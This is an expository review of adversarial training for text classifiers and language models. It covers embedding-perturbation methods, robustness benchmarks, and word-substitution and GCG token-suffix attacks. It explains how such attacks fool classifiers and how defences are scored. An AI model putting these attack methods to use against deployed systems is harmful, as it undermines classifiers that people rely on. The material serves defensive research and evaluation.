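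Random substitution can reduce accuracy on clean text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's clean accuracy dropped from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased, and attributes this to noise that links words with unrelated meanings. The paper's method, CISS, had certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, 7.2 and 6.8 points above the next best method.

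These results made certification plausible for large classifiers by 2022, but not through interval propagation. LEAF, which trains a transformer encoder, uses search for both training and evaluation, so its 63.3% on AG News is an upper bound on the encoder's accuracy against the worst single-character edit.

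## Accuracy on unaltered text

Text classifiers trained on perturbed embeddings usually make slightly fewer errors on unaltered text, while image classifiers trained to resist attacks usually make more errors on unaltered images. Much of this difference seems to come from how large the perturbations are and why researchers use them.

### Error rates with a recurrent network

Miyato and colleagues tested their two methods on five datasets. They pretrained each LSTM to predict the next word in the labelled and unlabelled texts together, then trained it as a classifier from the resulting weights. The baseline had the same pretraining, with dropout on its embeddings but no perturbation. All figures are test error rates.

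| Dataset | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

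Adversarial training lowered the error on every dataset. On IMDB it corrected a net 295 of 25,000 reviews, far more than sampling error would explain. On RCV1 it lowered the error by only 0.28 points. Virtual adversarial training lowered the RCV1 error by 0.35 points, and switching to a bidirectional LSTM lowered it by almost as much again, 0.34 points. Pretraining mattered more than either change. In Barham and Feizi's version of the IMDB experiment, it raised accuracy about three times as much as adversarial training did.

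### The random-noise control

Any perturbation makes the training data more varied, so part of the gain in accuracy might come from that variety rather than from using worst-case perturbations. To check this on IMDB, Miyato and colleagues replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise.

| Perturbation | Labelled reviews only | Labelled and unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.20% | 6.78% |
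| Worst-case | 6.21% | 5.91% |

Adding noise to the labelled reviews reduced error by about a sixth as much as adversarial training did. Virtual adversarial training also used the 50,000 unlabelled reviews, so its 5.91% error should be compared with the 6.78% error from adding noise to all the reviews.

On IMDB, the direction of the perturbation affected the error more than the unlabelled reviews did. Using the gradient to choose the direction lowered the error by 0.99 points with labelled reviews alone and by 0.87 points with labelled and unlabelled reviews together. Adding unlabelled reviews and the KL penalty lowered it by 0.42 points with noise and by 0.30 points with worst-case perturbations.

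Noise did relatively better in other experiments. On DBpedia it lowered the error to 0.85%, achieving nearly half the reduction that adversarial training did. Zhang and Yang (2018), in *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, compared several kinds of noise in convolutional networks on six tasks. Adversarial perturbations raised the average score on all six, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Gaussian noise did as well on one sentiment dataset and better on another, but it changed the other four scores by at most 0.1 points. Using the gradient made the gain more consistent but not much larger, and even the consistency is uncertain, because one of the two 0.4-point gains was on a task where the baseline's runs fluctuated by 2 points.

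### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

Virtual adversarial training raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the labelled sentences were too few and too short, at 20 words on average, so the KL term on unlabelled text overwhelmed the supervised loss. Training would then have favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

A likely reason is that the network soon fits its 9,596 labelled snippets, which leaves the ordinary loss with almost no gradient. The KL term then determines most of each update and holds the classifier to its own predictions, nearly a fifth of which are wrong. The number of unlabelled reviews can't be the whole reason, because the KL term is an average and doesn't grow with the number of texts.

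The result with both losses fits this explanation. The adversarial loss makes the labelled snippets harder to fit, so they keep influencing the updates. Adding it lowered the error to 16.6%, the lowest of all. Virtual adversarial training lowered the error on Rotten Tomatoes in later experiments by Sato and colleagues, so the failure isn't inherent to the dataset.

### FreeLB on GLUE

Pretrained transformers make fewer errors to begin with, so they have less to gain. On the GLUE test sets, *FreeLB* reports that its method raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa entry combined seven models for each task. For BERT, about two thirds of the gain came from RTE and CoLA, which have small training sets, while the scores on MRPC fell.

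Zhu and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. The table gives median development-set scores for RoBERTa-large, with the spread between seeds in brackets. CoLA's score is a correlation between predictions and correct labels, multiplied by 100. For the three largest tasks, the ordinary score is a published figure without a spread.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain |
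|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.61 (1.7) | 88.13 (1.2) | 2.5 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.69 (0.5) | 91.42 (0.7) | 0.7 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.57 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) | 3.6 |
| SST | 67,000 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.2 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.98 (0.2) | 0.3 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.60 (0.03) | 0.4 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.61 (0.1) | 0.4 |

The CoLA gain is nearly three times the larger of its two spreads across seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The RTE gain is about one and a half times the spread and amounts to seven sentence pairs in a development set of fewer than 300. On MRPC and SST, the gain is no larger than the spread.

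The size of FreeLB's gain also depends on the baseline. RoBERTa's published RTE score is 86.6, a point above Zhu and colleagues' own run, which reduces the gain to 1.5 points. The gain shrinks by a larger proportion on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. FreeLB raised development accuracy from 77.56% to 78.81%, but other researchers had already reported 78.43% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the test set, ordinary fine-tuning scored 72.1% and FreeLB scored 72.2%.

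Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021) found gains of a similar size with a single gradient step in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*. They perturbed the embedding table, so every occurrence of a word moved in the same way. This raised RoBERTa-large's average on seven GLUE tasks from 88.1 to 88.9, although RTE fell from 85.9 to 85.6. Adding a contrastive loss, which pulls each text's representation towards that of its perturbed copy and away from those of other texts, raised the average to 89.4. For this full method, the gains on MRPC, RTE and CoLA were not statistically significant.

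The last figure is probably inflated, because Pan and colleagues chose settings using the same development sets on which they report results. The full method had 120 combinations of extra settings to choose from. Even if the settings made no difference, the best of 120 runs would typically beat the average run by about two and a half standard deviations. The adversarial part alone required choosing among only four values of $\epsilon$, so its 0.8-point gain is more trustworthy.

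### Why robust image classifiers lose accuracy

With images, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *FreeLB* cites losses of up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that such losses can be unavoidable, even with unlimited training data.

Their proof uses an artificial task with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label. With $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.033. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is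 right 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who can move every feature by up to 0.2 can shift the average from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is nearly five points lower than the first classifier's.

No classifier can avoid this choice. Suppose that the strong feature is +1 and the weak features point to −1. Without an attack, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is true of 5% of inputs with that label. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is true of 95%. The two cases look identical, so a classifier that answers correctly in one is wrong in the other. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore buy at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. In general, if the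 strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, accuracy under an attack of size $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

The proof is not specific to images, and a review also contains many words that are each weakly related to its sentiment. But the proof requires a large perturbation. In the example, the adversary moves the weak features by the full distance between the averages of the two classes. If the adversary could move each feature by only 0.02, the classifier that averages the weak features would still be right 99.2% of the time, and there would be little reason to give up accuracy.

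### Small perturbations chosen for accuracy

Image researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to match an attack they want to resist, and accept the resulting clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues instead chose $\epsilon$ by validation accuracy. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, so a search that includes small values should seldom give accuracy far below the baseline. Differences between text and image results therefore partly reflect how $\epsilon$ was chosen.

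Accuracy on unaltered inputs tends to depend on whether researchers use adversarial training for regularisation or robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to regularise a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier's error on unaltered images fell. Jia and colleagues trained a text classifier to withstand every permitted synonym substitution, and its accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell about as much as the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' image classifier did on CIFAR-10. Loose bounds may account for part of the text classifier's drop in accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained on a full dataset became less accurate as the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ grew.

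Tsipras and colleagues still saw accuracy decline when they included unaltered images in each batch, so keeping the ordinary loss in the objective doesn't prevent the decline. This counts against another possible explanation, that most methods for text keep the ordinary loss whereas pure min-max training drops it.

### Small labelled sets

A regulariser helps most when training data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set for image classifiers. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As they added more, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. Zhang and Yang likewise found that perturbations helped more as they reduced the training data for a sentiment task. FreeLB's large gains on the small datasets RTE and CoLA fit the same pattern.

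However, small training sets don't explain all the results. Adversarial training removed 12% of the baseline's errors on DBpedia, which has 560,000 labelled texts, and 16% on IMDB, but only 4% on RCV1, which has fewer labelled texts than either. For text, more data seems to reduce the accuracy gain in percentage points without making it negative, at least at the sizes tested so far.

Pan and colleagues tested their method on intent classification, where a model identifies what a user is asking for. With half the training data, their full method averaged 94.5% on three datasets, compared with 94.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. These results don't establish that the method makes better use of small training sets, because they didn't report ordinary fine-tuning on half the data. If that scored 94%, the method would have added only half a percentage point.

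### Smoothness, margins and word neighbours

The gradient-norm approximation predicts that adversarial training makes the loss change more slowly around the training texts. The classifier should then make fewer mistakes on new texts that resemble them. Zhu and colleagues' measurements of how far the loss rises nearby support this only in part, since smoothness near a text is related to accuracy on new texts but predicts it poorly. On MRPC, as noted earlier, FreeLB's smaller rise came with lower accuracy. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model's loss rose 21 times as much as the ordinary model's, yet the PGD-trained model scored 0.9 points higher.

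A closely related explanation uses the margin, which is the distance from a text to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the margin is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The one-word text has a margin of 1.0, and one gradient step of size 1 changes it as follows.

| Loss used for the step | New weights | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.869, 0.934) | 1.336 | 1.047 |
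| Adversarial | (0.864, 0.838) | 1.283 | 1.066 |

The ordinary step gives the higher score, partly because it makes the weight vector longer, but the adversarial step gives the wider margin because it turns the vector further towards the embedding.

Miyato and colleagues compare their methods to support vector machines, which maximise a margin directly, and note that one had an error of 9.99% on IMDB. This comparison doesn't test the explanation, because the two systems differ in their features and pretraining as well as their margins. A better test would measure margins on new texts before and after adversarial training, and check whether the datasets with the largest increases in margin also have the largest gains in accuracy.

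The embeddings give more direct evidence of what the classifier learns. In Miyato and colleagues' IMDB model, adversarial training moved "bad" well down the list of neighbours of "good", and virtual adversarial training had almost the same effect. The cosine distance between the two words grew from 0.361 in the baseline to 0.463 and 0.464, respectively, but only to 0.377 with random noise. "Good" also moved from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". The nearest neighbours of "great" moved closer to it, so the embeddings didn't simply spread out.

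These changes make sense for sentiment classification, but Miyato and colleagues didn't test whether the changes caused the gain in accuracy. They could have checked by giving the new embeddings to a fresh network and training it normally, as Dong and colleagues later did to study robustness. The explanation fits transformers less well, because a brief fine-tuning run at a low learning rate barely changes the embeddings, and later layers can distinguish "good" from "bad" by context. FreeLB still raised accuracy in transformers.

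### Current language models

Studies from 2026 find gains in some settings and none in others. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) report the largest gains, using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. LoRA, for example, trains small matrices added to the existing weights, and BitFit trains only the bias terms. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, on a small part of Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, and computed each adversarial perturbation with one signed gradient step of $10^{-4}$ per coordinate.

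| What training changes | Gain in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| LoRA matrices | 23.6 |
| Bias terms (BitFit) | 16.0 |
| Small inserted layers (Adapter) | 13.3 |
| All parameters | 1.3 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that training only a small set of parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused. But a 23.6-point gain is large for such a small perturbation, and it may mean that the LoRA baseline hadn't finished learning the task. If so, a longer run or a higher learning rate might have closed much of the gap. The result from fine-tuning all the parameters is the most comparable with the earlier work, and it showed only a modest gain.

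The gains also shrank as the training set grew, and they didn't appear on every task. On BLESS, where the model classifies the relation between two words, accuracy was 89.83% with adversarial training and 89.81% without, even though the training set had only 1,000 examples.

Two older methods, FreeLB and SMART, gave mixed results on generative models. Cohen and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with LoRA on 200 examples from SQuAD and measured how often its answers matched the reference exactly. Ordinary training scored 58.92%, random noise on the embeddings 59.72%, FreeLB 57.00% and SMART 52.64%. With LLaMA-2-7B on questions about tweets, FreeLB raised the F1 score from 68.09 to 76.57, while SMART lowered it to 66.71. These models write answers instead of choosing labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers, but they show that a gain on BERT or RoBERTa doesn't guarantee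 one on a newer model.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for models that score texts, including rerankers, which order search results, and reward models, which rate other models' answers. Many kinds of adversarial training lowered the ordinary loss on development data and often improved average performance, though the improvement was less clear for reward models.

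Training on altered text gave no such benefit in *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which fine-tuned the released model Laya on 2,818 ordinary examples plus 761 altered ones. Some of the altered examples contained an inserted sentence naming one of the possible answers. A control model was trained on the same number of extra examples without the alterations, so the amount of data can't explain any difference. Across five versions of the training, clean accuracy fell by between 0.0 and 1.9 points, and every 95% interval included zero. The intervals rule out a gain of more than about 2 points but allow a loss of more than 4.

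Even when adversarial training helps, a method that needs less computation may help as much. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, built a system to judge whether arguments are logically valid, whether or not their conclusions are believable. In the English task with irrelevant premises, adding FreeLB to one version of the system raised its ranking score, which combines performance with a penalty for bias, from 45.03 to 57.53. Another version, which replaced FreeLB and a squared-error term with a KL penalty on the difference between predictions for a simple argument and a reworded one, also scored 57.53. The KL penalty doesn't require a search for perturbations, so Shaikh and colleagues dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

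The tie between FreeLB and the KL penalty is based on very few cases. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 190 arguments, with the system correct on 186 without FreeLB and 189 with either FreeLB or the KL penalty. Ordinary training had already reached 188. The larger model, trained with the KL penalty, was correct on all 190, so FreeLB could not improve on it.

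## Robustness to word substitution

Replacing a word replaces its embedding, so every text with substituted words is a particular perturbation of the original text's embeddings. An adversary who can choose any perturbation in a ball has more options than one who can only choose words. A classifier that withstands the first should therefore withstand the second. If $B(x)$ contains the permitted texts and $s(x')$ stands for the embeddings of text $x'$, then

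$$\max_{x'\in B(x)} \ell\big(s(x')\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\,\ell(s+r) \qquad \text{if } \|s(x')-s\|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } x'\in B(x).$$

The condition on the right is the weak premise. In the running example, the synonyms at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.1, 0.1)$ are 0.224 and 0.412 away from the original word. A ball of radius 0.5 contains both, and its highest loss, 0.474, exceeds the 0.390 at the worse synonym. But with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the highest loss in the ball is 0.371, so an attacker can raise the loss more by substituting the worse synonym than by any perturbation within the ball.

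The condition is harder to meet for longer texts. If twenty substitutions each move a word's embedding by 0.412, the text's embeddings move by $0.412\times\sqrt{20} = 1.84$ in total. Formento and colleagues argue that real word substitutions often exceed the usual limit on embedding perturbations, which they put at 0.5.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines a word's synonyms as its $k$ nearest words within a fixed distance, which limits how far a substitute can be from the original word. However, attacks often measure this distance in a separate set of embeddings, such as counter-fitted vectors, and two words that are close there can be far apart in the classifier's own embedding table.

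If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but adversarial training may still help, because a classifier whose loss rises slowly inside the ball may also be more stable just outside it. Determining how far this stability extends requires experiments.

### A benchmark with fixed limits on the attacker

Early papers on defences each chose their own attack settings, so their scores weren't comparable. Li and colleagues trained BERT with ten existing defences and one of their own, then attacked every model under the same four limits:

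- at most 50 candidate replacements for each word;
- changes to at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, or about 13 and 21 words in a text of average length;
- a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors;
- at most 50 queries to the classifier per word of text.

The defenders and attackers used different synonym lists. The table gives clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts. MixADA trains on mixtures of original and adversarial examples, and RanMASK hides random words and averages the predictions over many copies.

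| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
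| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
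| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Training on embedding perturbations helped against word substitution and barely reduced clean accuracy, but the gain depended on the dataset. Under TextFooler on AG News, PGD added 5.7 points and data augmentation added 19.5. On IMDB, PGD added 15.7 and augmentation only 8.7. Augmentation probably helped less on IMDB because the number of possible altered texts grows exponentially with length, so a fixed set of altered examples covers much less of what an attacker can do to a long review. Unlike training on embedding perturbations, augmentation also requires knowing the attack in advance.

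Small differences in the table mean little because a score near 30% on 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. FreeLB, TAVAT, InfoBERT and SAFER are therefore effectively tied under TextFooler on AG News.

FreeLB++, the method Li and colleagues propose, has a much clearer lead under TextFooler. It also leads under TextBugger, an attack that combines misspellings with word swaps, where it kept 55.9% accuracy on AG News against 45.0% for RanMASK, the next best. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, slightly below FreeLB and well below RanMASK. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that it has the highest accuracy on adversarial examples for both datasets.

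### FreeLB++ and the size of the perturbation

FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's projection onto the ball of radius $\epsilon$ and takes many more ascent steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB). After $t$ steps of length $\alpha$, the perturbation is at most $t\alpha$ longer than it was at the start. The number of steps therefore limits the perturbation's size, as $\epsilon$ does in FreeLB.

The one-word example runs for ten passes with a zero start and steps of 0.25. With the projection at 0.5, the perturbation stops growing after two steps, and the average loss over the ten passes is 0.449. Without the projection, each step lowers the score by another 0.25, and the average loss is 0.820. In that case, five of the ten perturbed copies are past the decision boundary, so the classifier has to learn to label them correctly instead of only becoming more confident on copies it already gets right.

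Li and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$ on AG News while keeping the projection.

| Method | $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

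Removing the projection gave exactly the same results as $\epsilon = 1$, because the perturbations never grew that large. For PGD, most of the improvement came between $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, which suggests that its weak result in the main benchmark was partly due to a small $\epsilon$. Larger perturbations also helped FreeLB against TextFooler, but showed no such trend against BERT-Attack.

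For PGD at $\epsilon = 1$, the paper reports 45.2% accuracy under TextFooler and an attack success rate of 55.3%. One of these figures must be wrong, because together they imply a clean accuracy of 101%.

Li and colleagues conclude that both clean accuracy and robustness rise with $\epsilon$. The table supports this for robustness to TextFooler, but FreeLB's clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower at $\epsilon = 1$ than at 0.1. That loss is still small compared with the gain of 9.7 points in accuracy under attack, and much smaller than the usual loss for image classifiers.

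In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, PGD training with a larger $\epsilon$ generally made models more robust to word substitutions, though typically less so than training directly on substitutions.

### When perturbed words become other words

More search steps improve accuracy only up to a point. In Li and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods without projection. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that very long searches produce examples too unlike the original text.

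Formento and colleagues mapped the perturbed embeddings back to words to see what such examples contain. After about 30 large steps, a sports story in which Tiger Woods "already lost out on the majors" had become a string that included "strong lost partners love the majors". They report that adversarial training works worse when it uses so many steps that words frequently change. This limits the argument for a larger ball, because a ball large enough to reach the synonyms extends equally far in every other direction, and most of what lies there is not a paraphrase.

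The retest of FreeLB++ in the paper that introduced SemRoDe also shows that FreeLB++'s advantage depends on the task. The retest used 500 attacked texts per dataset and one training run per BERT model.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | FreeLB++ | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Clean accuracy | 96.2% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| AG News | Under TextFooler | 30.4% | 52.8% | 69.4% |
| SST | Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 90.8% | 94.2% |
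| SST | Under TextFooler | 11.4% | 16.8% | 40.2% |
| MR | Clean accuracy | 86.0% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| MR | Under TextFooler | 13.8% | 16.4% | 39.0% |

The AG News result agrees well with that of Li and colleagues. On the two sets of short film reviews, however, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under attack by only 3 to 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The sentiment of a short sentence may depend on a single word, whereas a news story usually contains several clues to its topic.

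SemRoDe returns to real altered texts but doesn't apply the negative log-likelihood to them. It runs an attack once to alter 10% of the training set, then minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi(h_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi(h'_i)\Big\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are BERT's summaries of original and altered texts and $\varphi$ maps them into a space with more dimensions. The second term, known as maximum mean discrepancy, makes the two groups of summaries similar on average. It ignores labels, so in principle it could reduce the distance by moving altered positive reviews towards unaltered negative ones. Formento and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

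Although the gains are described as consistent whichever attack supplies the training examples, on AG News, training BERT on PWWS examples lowered accuracy under PWWS itself from 56.2% with ordinary training to 45.0%, and gave only 35.0% under TextFooler. Accuracy also depends on the attack's search method. On MR, SemRoDe kept about 39% accuracy under the search used in training, but only 28.2% under a beam search and 27.4% under a plain greedy search.

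### How the attacker's limits set the score

A model's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on the limits placed on the attack. Formento and colleagues varied two of these limits separately for TextFooler on MR, where ordinary BERT and the SemRoDe model had similar clean accuracy.

| Limit on the attacker | Ordinary | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate per word | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 5 candidates | 44.6% | 56.2% |
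| 10 candidates | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| 50 candidates | 13.8% | 39.4% |
| 100 candidates | 12.0% | 32.6% |
| Similarity of at least 0.96 | 62.2% | 70.4% |
| Similarity of at least 0.92 | 40.4% | 54.2% |
| Similarity of at least 0.83 | 14.0% | 39.0% |
| Similarity of at least 0.67 | 13.6% | 38.4% |

The same ordinary classifier keeps between 12% and 76% of its predictions correct, and the defence adds between 0 and about 26 points. Li and colleagues chose their limit of 50 candidates because raising it further made little difference to the attacks they tested. That makes the limit sensible for measuring an attack's strength, but it doesn't show that all 50 candidates are synonyms.

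The query limit probably stopped few of TextFooler's attacks on ordinary BERT on AG News. These used an average of 317 queries, while the limit for a text of average length was 2,200. The limit mainly excluded more thorough methods, such as Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which Li and colleagues found very slow and ineffective within the limit. The benchmark thus measures resistance to fast greedy searches, and Huang and colleagues' exhaustive tests showed how much a fast search can miss.

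A defence can also score well by making the search harder without making the classifier more stable. TextFooler looks for the replacement that most reduces the probability of the correct label. SAFER and RanMASK can average the scores of their random copies or take a vote. When nearly every copy votes the same way, a single word swap leaves the result unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which swap to keep. For SAFER on AG News, switching from averaging to voting raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the search being harder for the attacker and recommend averaging when comparing defences, as they did in their main results.

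Defenses also score higher when they use the same synonyms as the attacker. When Li and colleagues gave the defenses the attackers' synonym lists, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. This helps explain why ASCC did so much better in its own paper than in the benchmark. Developers can't rely on this advantage, because an attacker can use a different thesaurus.

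### Do altered texts keep their label?

All these scores rest on the assumption that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. Software usually checks this with a similarity score, and researchers have often asked people to rate how similar the original and altered texts are. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They propose asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the meaning is preserved, and accepting only texts whose average rating reaches a set threshold.

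*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey of 378 adults, who gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of original texts but only 71.86% of altered ones. Accuracy on the altered texts varied widely among the nine attacks used to produce them. It was over 80% for four attacks, not significantly different from accuracy on the originals, but between 50% and 60% for two others, hardly better than guessing.

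The 17-point gap is large enough to affect the benchmark. TextFooler fooled ordinary BERT on about 82% of the IMDB reviews. If a sixth of those successes had changed or obscured the sentiment, discarding them would raise BERT's accuracy under attack from 10.3% to as much as 24%. The increase would be smaller if the attack could find valid replacements for the discarded texts. Li and colleagues' limits may also have produced better texts than those in the survey.

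Invalid examples can also distort the ranking of defences, because a classifier counts as robust if its prediction stays the same even when a substitution has changed the sentiment. Training with large perturbations could raise a score partly by making the classifier less sensitive to words that matter. To separate this effect from real robustness, researchers would have to attack each defended model and score it only on texts that human readers had checked.

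People also find it hard to write valid adversarial examples. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compares word substitutions by crowdworkers with those of automated attacks. Every method introduced grammatical errors, and the human substitutions increased the number of errors in 34.7% of the texts. According to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), the human examples were no better than the automated ones once they had to preserve sentiment, grammar and naturalness. But people chose more common words, and their replacements were closer in meaning to the originals than those of most attacks. The software is therefore not the only cause of the difficulty. Many texts may have few natural substitutions that fool the classifier, in which case ordinary classifiers are less fragile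 than their scores suggest.

### Larger classifiers

The models in these benchmarks are small by current standards. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Their attacks add a short string of tokens to a text instead of replacing its words, which largely avoids changing the text's correct label. They ruled out label changes by construction on two tasks and checked samples from the others by hand. Because the attacks don't replace words, the results are only indirect evidence about robustness to synonym substitution.

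Increasing model size alone didn't reliably improve robustness. The GCG attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the text. On IMDB, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation in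 total, because each round required more.

The attacker still had the advantage at each model size Howe and colleagues studied. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate on the spam task with less than double the computation. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so they suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack. This suggestion extrapolates beyond the sizes they trained and assumes the attacker keeps using the same kind of attack.

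Training against strings at the end of a text protected large models fairly well when the string came 90% of the way through, and small models less well. It didn't reliably protect any model, large or small, when the string came at the beginning.

### A hybrid defence from 2026

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested FreeLB on Llama 3 8B, a generative model, against TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and character changes. FEVER tests fact-checking, HotpotQA tests combining several facts, and CSQA and SIQA test common sense. Their "geometric" defence removes the strongest shared direction from the model's internal representation of each text.

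| Dataset | Undefended, clean | FreeLB, clean | Undefended, attacked | FreeLB, attacked | Geometric, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% | 76.3% |
| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% | 76.3% |
| CSQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% | 70.5% |
| SIQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 75.5% |

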